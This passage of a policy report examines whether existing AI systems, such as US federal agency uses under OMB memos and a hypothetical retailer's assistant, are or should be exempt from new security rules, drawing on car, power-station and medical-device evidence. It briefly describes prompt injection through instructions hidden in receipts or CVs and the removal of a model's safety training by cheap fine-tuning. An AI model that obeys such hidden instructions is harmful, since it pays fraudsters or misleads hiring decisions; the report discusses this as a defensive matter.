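In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, gave them until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards around their most consequential uses of AI or stop those uses. By comparison, the EU's AI Act gives public authorities until August 2030 to bring older high-risk systems up to standard. The OMB order covered "new and existing AI", so it tested whether a fixed deadline works for systems already in service. Agencies reported stopping very few uses, and some removed uses from the rules by reclassifying them.

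### Two memoranda and two deadlines

OMB had set a similar deadline once before, in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), a 2024 memorandum issued under President Biden. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt a set of minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it, though OMB could grant extensions of up to a year. OMB acknowledged in a footnote that the practices work best early in a system's development. For systems past that point, it suggested asking suppliers to voluntarily provide updated documentation or tests.

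The Department of Homeland Security had 29 such uses in operation at the first deadline, according to *Department of Homeland Security reveals nearly 160 ways it's using AI*, an article in FedScoop, a government technology news site. The department's chief AI officer, Eric Hysen, said he had reviewed and approved each use and waived none of the practices. OMB granted the department five short extensions.

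The Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memo merged the two categories into "high-impact AI" and kept most of the practices. It dropped the extensions but added an exemption for pilot programmes. Langevin (2026) points out in *Who Governs Government AI?* that agencies also gained more discretion, for example over how often to reassess a system. She expects agencies with few technical staff to struggle to use that discretion well.

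### What counts as high-impact, and what agencies must do

A use of AI is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety, critical infrastructure, or sensitive government information, among other things. OMB presumes that 15 kinds of use meet this test, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and detecting fraud against government services. The rules don't cover intelligence agencies or national security systems.

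The US rules depend on what an agency does with a model, while Australia's order on DeepSeek targeted one company's products. The same chatbot can therefore be high-impact when a benefits office uses it and exempt when a press office does.

Most of the seven required practices protect people from wrong or unfair decisions, and only some of them help against attackers.

| Practice | Value against attackers | Difficulty for a system already in use |
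|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Could include simulated attacks, but need not | The test comes late; an agency without access to the model can send it queries and study the answers |
| Impact assessment, with independent review | Some, if the reviewer considers attacks | Needs a summary of the training data, which the supplier may not have kept |
| Ongoing monitoring | High, because agencies must look for harm to "performance and security" | Can start at any time |
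| Staff training | Some, if staff learn to recognise manipulated answers | Can start at any time |
| Human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable | High, because it limits what a manipulated system can do | May require changes to the software |
| Human review and appeals | Low, though appeals may reveal an attack's victims | Can use an existing appeals process |
| Feedback from users and the public | Low | Can start at any time |

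OMB lists deliberate manipulation of AI as a source of risk but leaves out risks to the security of training data and of the material a model reads. Agencies handle the security of the wider computer system through a separate process called authorisation to operate. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the Washington research group Brookings, reports that officials grant this authorisation after assessing a system's security at one point in time, and usually reassess it only after a major change. An agency could therefore complete all seven practices without testing whether its AI obeys instructions hidden in a document.

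Suppose a federal agency runs an assistant much like the furniture retailer's. Since 2023, it has read applications from small businesses and approved emergency grants. As the deadline approached, the agency could adopt the practices or switch the assistant off, but it also had three ways to keep it running without full compliance:

- The chief AI officer could waive a practice after finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or be "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer would have to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and review it every year.
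- The agency could call the assistant a pilot, if it was limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certified it.
- An official could decide that the assistant was not high-impact after all, perhaps because an employee signs off each grant.

OMB had made the presumption easier to overturn. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could overturn it. The officer had to base the decision on a documented risk assessment of the particular system and report it to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, another official can overturn the presumption by sending the chief AI officer a written explanation. The agency must still publish a summary, but OMB receives the full reasoning only if it asks.

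### What agencies reported in April 2026

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply and compared the agencies' statements with their published inventories of AI uses. The table gives some of the results from *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What its inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Labor | It had adopted every practice, and had paused or ended any use that fell short | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details |
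| Department of Veterans Affairs | It had complied | Compliance details for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | It had removed uses that fell short, and its one high-impact use had proper safeguards | Monitoring plans unfinished and no completed independent review for that use |
| State Department | It had decommissioned no uses | One high-impact pilot retired; no appeals process listed for the other two high-impact uses |
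| General Services Administration | It had not had to terminate any use for non-compliance | No risk levels for any use |
| Environmental Protection Agency | It was still confirming the status of its uses | One use reclassified as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use not yet compliant |
| Department of Energy | No reply | Both deployed high-impact uses reclassified as not high-impact |

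The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services neither replied nor posted an updated inventory. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses.

The General Services Administration's statement could mean that all its high-impact uses passed, or that it had none to which the duty to stop applied, and its inventory does not show which. The Department of Labor did not say how many uses it had paused or ended. Even a careful reader can mistake such statements for compliance. FedScoop's *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* listed NASA, the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency among those that had fulfilled the requirements, despite the gaps in their inventories.

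Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop described only one, in which the Department of Energy waived independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had already classified the tool as not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver.

The deadline did improve the public record. Agencies already had to publish an inventory every year, but around the deadline several added details about their safeguards. OMB published the government-wide inventory for 2025 on 14 April. It lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, about half of them deployed or in pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses, up from 351 in the equivalent categories a year earlier.

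Brookings found that over 85% of deployed high-impact uses still lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Some agencies may have supplied it in later updates, and a blank entry doesn't prove that a safeguard is absent. But OMB required agencies to have the safeguards in place by 3 April or stop using the systems, and most of these systems were still running.

### Homeland Security's late update

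The Department of Homeland Security posted its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. The department has over 50 high-impact uses at various stages, and by then it had filled in most of the information about safeguards. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, asked what had been happening to those uses between April and July. The department did not reply to FedScoop. It was under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days around the time of the deadline, though agencies had known the date for a year.

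The Department of Homeland Security had retired four uses since January, three of them high-impact. The oldest was Hurricane Score, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since February 2019 to rate how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending. The department gave FedScoop no reason for retiring it, and Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that it hadn't worked as intended. If the deadline was the reason, an exemption for existing systems would have let the department keep using it.

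Other tools stayed in use under a different label. ICE's licence-plate tool had been operational since September 2025, but the new inventory listed it as a pilot and no longer described its safeguards. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers without explanation and deleted the safeguard details it had published. The update also showed that ICE had been using a translation tool since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

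The Transportation Security Administration, by contrast, raised one screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards. In October, however, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

### How uses stopped being high-impact

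Most uses kept their classification when the rules changed. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged under the Biden rules, 175 were still high-impact and 32 were not. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department law enforcement uses, including one that helps FBI field offices sort threats. Another eight uses, which had not been flagged before, became high-impact.

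Those figures leave out uses that agencies did not classify as high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found 110 uses that agencies first presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not, about one for every four they classified as high-impact. Many agencies said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. The Department of Health and Human Services listed only two high-impact uses out of nearly 450, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* It had downgraded a tool that collects information about the parents of children separated from their families, saying the tool only extracts data from notices. The Department of Homeland Security gave a similar reason for a tool called ELITE, telling FedScoop that it produces only "normalized address data".

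Agencies can have good reasons for such decisions. An assistant that drafts routine emails probably doesn't need an appeals process. NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI was still in research, and that it had assessed three possible high-impact uses and decided that none qualified. But offices in the same department applied the test differently. Brookings found that ICE treated uses as not high-impact if the AI's output wasn't the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection called similar uses high-impact even when the output wasn't the only basis.

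In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that most uses of AI in hiring, including evaluating applicants, are not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the office reasoned that an official who independently reviews the evidence and the AI's logic supplies the justification for the decision. The office's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Anex-Ries replied that a tool that assesses and recommends candidates can heavily influence who gets the job.

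On security, Anex-Ries has the better argument. If an applicant hides an instruction in a CV, as in David C's example, a recruiter who reads every CV closely may notice that the model's recommendation makes no sense, but one who relies on the model's summaries will not. Independent review takes staff time, which some agencies lack, according to an IT official at the Department of Agriculture cited in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026). If the review becomes a formality, the model effectively makes the decision, but the agency has no duty under M-25-21 to monitor the model for manipulation.

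OMB's own text supports a broader test. It says that a use can be high-impact even with human oversight, and that AI can create risks when it "merely informs" a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would cover the CV tool, though it might also cover a program that only alphabetizes applications.

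An agency can also report no high-impact uses because it has no way of finding them. In April, the Small Business Administration had identified none. In September, its inspector general reported that the agency had no process for identifying them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The auditors also found that a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans was missing from the inventory. They considered the pilot high-impact, but the agency's managers disagreed, even though the model might flag a business's loan as fraudulent. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one for a process to identify high-impact uses.

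### Why so few uses ended

The small number of terminations could mean that the rules worked. Agencies had been preparing since March 2024, and they had already reviewed many of the same systems to meet the first deadline. They may have repaired or retired the worst ones before April 2026. About 9% of the uses in the 2025 inventory were retired, although that figure includes retirements for any reason.

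Agencies can also add many of the missing safeguards without turning a system off. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI to help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. Stopping such a tool because its feedback form wasn't ready could harm patients more than letting it run for another month. The department completed the compliance entries for 90 uses and withdrew or retired four, which is roughly the result a successful review might produce.

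The public record cannot confirm that explanation. Agencies must document their tests under M-25-21 but don't have to publish the results, so an agency that found and fixed a serious flaw in March may publish much the same entry as one that only filled in a form. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* complains that most descriptions of uses are a single sentence. Friedler noted that the Department of Veterans Affairs published more about its safeguards in 2024 than in 2025.

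The inventories are also self-reported. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had earlier recommended that the Department of Homeland Security start checking that its own entries were accurate. Such checks would show whether a use exists and is described correctly, but not whether the system can resist an attack. An auditor would learn more about the invented grants assistant by submitting 40 false applications containing hidden instructions, as the retailer's head of technology did with receipts, and counting how many it approved.

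## Should existing systems be exempt from new security rules?

The US government gave its agencies a year to bring existing AI up to standard, while the EU exempted many older high-risk systems until their design changes. The US Congress faced the same choice when it wrote security duties for medical devices. Economists have studied it since the early 1980s, mostly for cars and power stations. Their findings favour covering existing systems where an attack would hurt other people, but some exemptions from particular duties make sense.

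### The case for exemption

Supporters of exemption can argue that applying new rules to existing systems is unfair. The furniture retailer bought its assistant in 2023, before governments had published their guidance, and planned its spending accordingly. The US Congress used similar reasoning in 1977, when it exempted existing industrial plants from new pollution controls. According to the magazine Regulation (2006), the argument was that a sudden change would upset owners' expectations and discourage investment, and that controls cost less to install during construction. For AI, supporters can also argue that the retailer cannot produce test results its software firm never recorded, that a small shop has no security staff, and that operators may replace their old models soon anyway.

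Fairness is a good reason not to punish the retailer for what it did in 2023, but a weaker reason to exempt it in 2028 from a rule the government announced in 2026. An exemption would also be unfair to a rival that opens next year, which would have to pay for protections the retailer avoids, and to customers, who never agreed to bear the risk that the assistant might leak their data.

The cost argument for exempting existing systems is stronger for expensive protections, such as retraining a model, than for inexpensive ones, such as lowering a refund limit. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005), a review of the evidence on pollution rules, accepts that controls are often cheaper to build into a new plant than to add to an old one. But it also cites an estimate by Swift for small gas turbines that produce both heat and power. These turbines were already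 clean, and US rules for new plants required further controls that cost more than $25,000 per ton of pollution removed. Removing a ton at existing plants would have cost between a twenty-fifth and a seventy-fifth as much.

Similarly, a fourth layer of filtering may add little security to a new AI assistant with tight permissions, while a single approval step could greatly improve the security of an old one that can pay refunds to anyone.

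Missing records are a good reason to exempt operators from duties that depend on those records. The European Commission made a concession of this kind for older general-purpose models. But the retailer can start logging without the software firm's test results, so their absence doesn't justify exempting it from every duty.

The shortage of staff is a harder objection to answer. If nobody at a small firm knows how to carry out a duty, imposing it will produce paperwork at best. An exemption would remove the paperwork but leave the system just as vulnerable, and criminals who scan the internet for open servers do not skip small firms. The shortage is a better reason to give small operators money, ready-made settings or outside help than to exempt them.

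### The case for coverage

AI systems that are exempt from new security rules may come under more attack as other systems become more secure, because attackers can choose their targets. Suppose 100 shops run assistants that can pay refunds, and a new rule leads 90 of the shops to require staff approval, while the other ten are exempt. A fraudster who emails the same false receipt to all 100 will collect money from the ten, and may then concentrate on them. Exempting old cars from emissions rules doesn't have this effect, because an old car pollutes the same amount however clean other cars become.

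This argument applies best to criminals who will take money from anyone. An intelligence agency that wants one ministry's files will attack that ministry even if there are easier targets elsewhere. But it may still look for the ministry's weakest system, because an intruder who gets into one machine can often reach others on the same network.

Two further arguments for covering existing systems are that some old systems stay in use for years and that an exemption gives operators a reason to keep them. Both arguments depend on evidence about what operators do.

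### How long do models stay in use?

Evidence on how long models stay in use is patchy. Developers publish dates for hosted models, and some government agencies publish dates for their own systems, but private operators rarely have to tell anyone when they retire a model. The four examples in the table are not a representative sample.

| Model or system | Available or in use from | Until | Time |
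|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, from Anthropic | May 2025 | June 2026 | About 13 months |
| GPT-4.1, in OpenAI's API | April 2025 | January 2027 (planned) | About 21 months |
| Two 2024 versions of GPT-4o, in OpenAI's API | 2024 | January 2027 (planned) | Over 2 years |
| Hurricane Score, used by US immigration officials | February 2019 | Between January and July 2026 | About 7 years |

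The claim that deployed models are quickly replaced is roughly right for hosted models, but nothing forces an operator to replace a model it has downloaded. In its 2025 scans, SentinelLABS found that model families from mid-2024 were still among the most common on exposed servers. US agencies had retired about 9% of the AI uses in their 2025 inventory. If they retired 9% of the remaining uses each year, about half would still be running after seven years. This estimate is crude because many of the uses were new and an agency can change the model without ending the use.

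Replacing the model may leave the rest of the system unchanged. If the retailer moved its assistant to a 2026 model but kept the old settings, the new model could still pay £50 to anyone.

Even where operators do replace their models quickly, this is also a weak argument for an exemption. An operator that will replace its model within 18 months doesn't need an exemption from a rule that starts in two years. Operators that keep their systems longest gain the most from an exemption.

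### Are older models less dangerous because they are less capable?

Older models are usually less capable, so they matter somewhat less for misuse, where a person uses a model to harm somebody else. Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor scored 33%.

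Someone looking for a free hacking tool therefore has little reason to choose the old model. Even if Moonshot could recall every copy of it, that would achieve little while anyone could download the better one. Training a model to refuse hacking requests doesn't help much, because users can undo the training. Gomes cites researchers who used ten examples and OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove a model's safety training for less than $0.20.

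The comparison covers only two models and one kind of misuse. An older model that fails most of a hacking test may still be able to write a convincing phishing email.

It is also weak evidence of whether an old system is itself vulnerable. The retailer's assistant would probably do badly on any hacking test, but it can still follow an instruction hidden in a receipt. If anything, the Kimi scores are a reason to protect older systems sooner, because attackers can now download a much better tool for breaking into them.

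### Why a rule for new products can keep old ones in use

In 1982, the economist Howard Gruenspecht showed how a pollution standard for new cars could increase pollution from old ones. Stavins explains the reasoning through an owner's decision to repair a car or scrap it. The owner scraps the car if

repair cost > value in working order − value as scrap

Stricter emissions standards for new cars can keep old, dirty cars on the road, which economists call the Gruenspecht effect. Suppose a car needs a $900 repair. It would be worth $1,000 in working order and is worth $200 as scrap, so the repair adds only $800 and the owner scraps it. A stricter standard then makes new cars more expensive. Some buyers turn to used cars instead, which raises this car's value in working order to $1,200. The repair now adds $1,000, so the owner pays for it.

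There is no comparable market in second-hand shop assistants, but Stavins also gives a more general model that does not need one. A machine earns its owner a steady amount each year, while its maintenance costs rise with age. The owner does best by replacing it at the age T when

NR − C(T) = rΠ

NR is the machine's yearly revenue minus all costs except maintenance, C(T) is the yearly cost of maintenance at age T, and r is the interest rate. Π is the present value of starting again with a new machine and continuing to replace it at the best time. The left side is what the old machine still earns in a year, and the right side is what the owner loses by delaying its replacement for a year.

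A rule that makes new machines more expensive reduces Π, so the owner keeps the old machine until maintenance has reduced its earnings further. In a fully competitive market, Π is zero, and the rule delays replacement through prices instead. Businesses buy the more expensive machines only if they can charge more for what the machines produce, and that higher price also makes old machines worth running for longer.

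Politics helps to explain why governments choose such rules anyway. Stavins points out that established firms gain from a rule that raises costs for newcomers. Owners of existing products can also organise against a rule, while future buyers don't. In the 1960s, California's car owners defeated a requirement to add pollution controls to their cars. Companies that already sell AI systems have the same political advantage over companies that don't exist yet.

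### What happened with cars and power stations

According to Stavins, Gruenspecht estimated that the US emissions standards for 1981 cars reduced new car sales by 2% to 5% over the first five years. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell from the start.

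The increases were temporary. Gruenspecht calculated that by 1990, carbon monoxide emissions were 4.5% lower and hydrocarbon emissions 15% lower than they would have been without the standards. He also found that paying owners $250 to scrap 15-year-old cars would have reduced pollution more than the standards did.

Later research supports the basic idea, though the effect is usually too small to make a rule useless. In *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015) estimated that 13% to 16% of the fuel savings expected from US fuel economy standards are lost because people keep older cars for longer.

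*Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, by Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, provides the best evidence that a rule for new products can work. It uses half a century of US pollution tests. Air pollution per mile from new vehicles fell by over 99% after standards began in the 1960s, and the standards caused at least half of the fall. The benefits of the standards introduced in the 2000s were 10 to 15 times their costs.

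However, vehicles more than 10 to 15 years old now produce most of the pollution, and they are largely exempt from the standards. Jacobsen and colleagues estimated that the United States could gain about $300 billion by basing annual registration fees on the damage each kind of vehicle does, mainly because owners would scrap the dirtiest ones. Charging these fees only on new vehicles would do more harm than good, because it would encourage people to keep old ones. The researchers warn that higher fees could fall hardest on poorer households, which tend to drive older cars. Small businesses with old AI systems might face a similar burden.

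The evidence from power stations is more mixed. One study that Stavins reviews found that environmental regulation increased the age of US plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983. But the same study mostly found no significant link between a plant's age and its emissions, so keeping old equipment does not always lead to higher emissions.

US power plants also lost their exemption if their owners made a major change that increased emissions. Stavins argues that this discouraged efficiency improvements and even maintenance, because the rules did not clearly separate upkeep from modification and owners feared losing the exemption. Developers of exempt hiring tools in Europe may likewise worry that a security fix would end their exemption.

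### A worked illustration

The following yearly figures are invented. An operator pays 100 to run an old AI system that causes 30 in expected harm to other people, such as customers whose data an attacker might steal. The operator can replace the system with an ordinary new one or a more secure new one, or secure the old one for a further 25.

| Option | Cost to the operator | Expected harm to others | Total |
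|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old system as it is | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Replace it with an ordinary new system | 90 | 25 | 115 |
| Replace it with a secured new system | 105 | 5 | 110 |
| Secure the old system and keep it | 125 | Whatever harm remains | At least 125 |

The operator considers only its own costs. With no rule, it buys the ordinary new system for 90, and the total cost to everyone is 115.

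Suppose the government requires security in new systems but exempts old ones. The cheapest lawful replacement costs 105, so the operator keeps the old system for 100. The total rises to 130, which is worse than having no rule. If the rule covers both old and new systems, keeping the old one costs 125, so the operator buys the secured replacement for 105. The total falls to 110.

The answer changes if the old system is nearly harmless. Suppose it only tells customers the shop's opening hours and isn't connected to anything valuable, so its expected harm is 3. The operator keeps it if it's exempt, for a total of 103. If the rule covers both systems, the operator replaces it and the total is 110, so the exemption is better by 7. The two policies are equally good when the old system's expected harm is 10, and covering both is better above that.

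The cost of security matters too. If a secured new system cost 95, the operator would replace the old one even with an exemption. But suppose the new system stayed at its original cost, and a simple control costing 3 reduced the old system's harm from 30 to 5. Under a rule that accepted this control, the operator would keep the old system for 103. Cost and remaining harm would total 108, less than with the secured replacement. A government therefore needs to know roughly what an old system can do and how much it would cost to protect, which it can't learn from the system's age.

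### How far the evidence applies to AI

Stavins lists conditions that make exemptions more harmful, including a product that naturally lasts a long time. Hosted models usually don't last long, but a downloaded model's weights never wear out, and some systems stay in service for many years.

Another condition is that new products are improving quickly. Some leading AI models have become much harder to jailbreak, but newer models are not reliably more secure, so encouraging operators to replace old models will help only if they choose the replacements carefully.

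A third condition is that old products do more damage as they age. Similarly, an unchanged AI system becomes riskier as people publish new attacks.

AI also differs from the cars Stavins considered because an exemption for a model or design can cover more systems every year. The number of exempt cars can only fall after a cut-off date, but anyone with a copy of an old open-weight model can make another, and the EU's AI Act lets a company go on selling an exempt design to new customers.

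The car evidence probably overstates the need for regulation in other cases. A driver bears very little of the harm from their own exhaust, but the retailer pays for most fraudulent refunds, so it already has a reason to fix its assistant. That reason is much weaker when an attacker harms others, by stealing customers' addresses or using the retailer's server to reach another company.

Nobody has measured the Gruenspecht effect for AI security rules, most of which are too new or don't yet apply. Research on cars and power stations suggests that a costly rule covering only new systems will lead some operators to keep old ones, but it gives no basis for estimating how many.

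### What happened to older medical devices

American hospitals have several years' experience with a security law that covers only new products. Under an amendment that became law in December 2022, manufacturers seeking US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorisation for a device with software and an internet connection must show that it is secure. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* lists what they must provide, including a plan for dealing with newly discovered flaws, processes for supplying patches, and a list of the device's software components.

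The law does not apply to applications submitted before 29 March 2023. If a manufacturer later changes an older device in a way that needs FDA review, the law applies to the new application. The FDA generally adjusts what information it recommends including based on the type of change and whether the change affects security. This should make small repairs less daunting than if every change required the full paperwork.

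The law seems to have worked for new devices. Michelle Jump, whose company advises device manufacturers, told a congressional hearing in April 2025 that the FDA's new powers had driven the most effective push for compliance of her career. The hearing record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Aging Technology, Emerging Threats* (2025), is much less encouraging about older devices. The subcommittee's chairman, Gary Palmer, said that a device's hardware can last 10 to 30 years, but its software becomes obsolete much sooner.

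Officials mainly dealt with older devices through advice, research and warnings about particular products. The FDA has guidance on managing security after a device goes on sale, but the trade news site MedTech Dive reported that the FDA's 2023 guidance for new applications had no provisions for protecting products already on the market. The FDA also paid the research non-profit MITRE to study the problem. MITRE's *Managing Legacy Medical Device Cybersecurity Risks* (2023) recommended collecting data on old devices, sharing information about flaws, designing devices with parts that hospitals can upgrade separately, and having large hospitals help small ones.

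Earlier reports had suggested leasing devices or paying hospitals to replace them, as in the "cash for clunkers" scheme for cars. MITRE found that few hospitals had adopted these ideas. Leasing often costs more than buying, and a payment for a new device may not cover training and changes to the network. When a large hospital does replace an old device, a smaller hospital may buy it, even though the smaller one has fewer people to look after it and is less able to manage the risk.

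MITRE also warned that simply removing old devices could endanger patients. A rural hospital may have to choose between an insecure scanner and no scanner. Christian Dameff, an emergency doctor and security researcher, told the hearing that he had seen one hospital system buy parts for an old CT scanner on eBay because it couldn't afford a new one. He added that people with both the security and engineering skills needed are scarce even in cities.

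A security weakness can last for years. In January 2025, US agencies warned of a backdoor in a patient monitor made by the Chinese company Contec, which had been on the American market since 2011. The backdoor could let someone at an outside internet address download files to the monitor and run them. The FDA advised hospitals on how to reduce the risk, and officials knew of no patient who had been harmed. But Dameff said that nobody knew how many of the monitors American hospitals had, or where they were.

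Without a count of the old devices in use before and after March 2023, nobody can tell whether the law led hospitals to keep them longer, which makes the exemption difficult to judge. The hearing reached no immediate solutions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *Key Messaging from ‘Aging Technology, Emerging Threats’* (2025).

More recent figures suggest that the problem remains serious. Hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to their equipment, according to a company announcement, *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices* (Hodson, 2026). The contract is part of a US government programme to develop tools that help hospitals find and fix flaws faster. Hospitals will also need to adopt encryption that can withstand future quantum computers. *Critical Medical Devices Unable to Support PQC Transition*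 (Coker, 2026) reports that the security company Forescout found that only 6% of internet-connected medical devices can support it. These figures cover devices of all ages, so the exemption explains only part of the problem.

Hospitals that cannot patch a device can still restrict what it connects to. Zorz (2026), in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, interviewed Davy Preuveneers of the Belgian university KU Leuven about this approach. Restricting a device's connections is much like limiting the permissions of an AI assistant whose weights nobody can repair. But even familiar precautions spread slowly without a requirement or enough staff. Erik Decker, head of information security at a hospital group, told the hearing that only 55% of hospitals had adopted the recommended practices for securing devices.

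Replacing AI is often easier than replacing medical equipment. The furniture retailer could turn off its assistant for a week and have staff answer customers' emails, and it could install a new model without buying a new machine. It therefore needs an indefinite exemption less than a rural hospital with one scanner does. An AI model inside that scanner would be harder to replace, because the hospital would have to rely on the manufacturer to change it.

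MITRE defines a "legacy" device as one that cannot be reasonably protected against current threats, whatever its age. By that definition, a hospital can buy a legacy device today. An AI system launched in 2027 on an unsupported model would also be a legacy system, but an exemption based only on dates would treat it as new.
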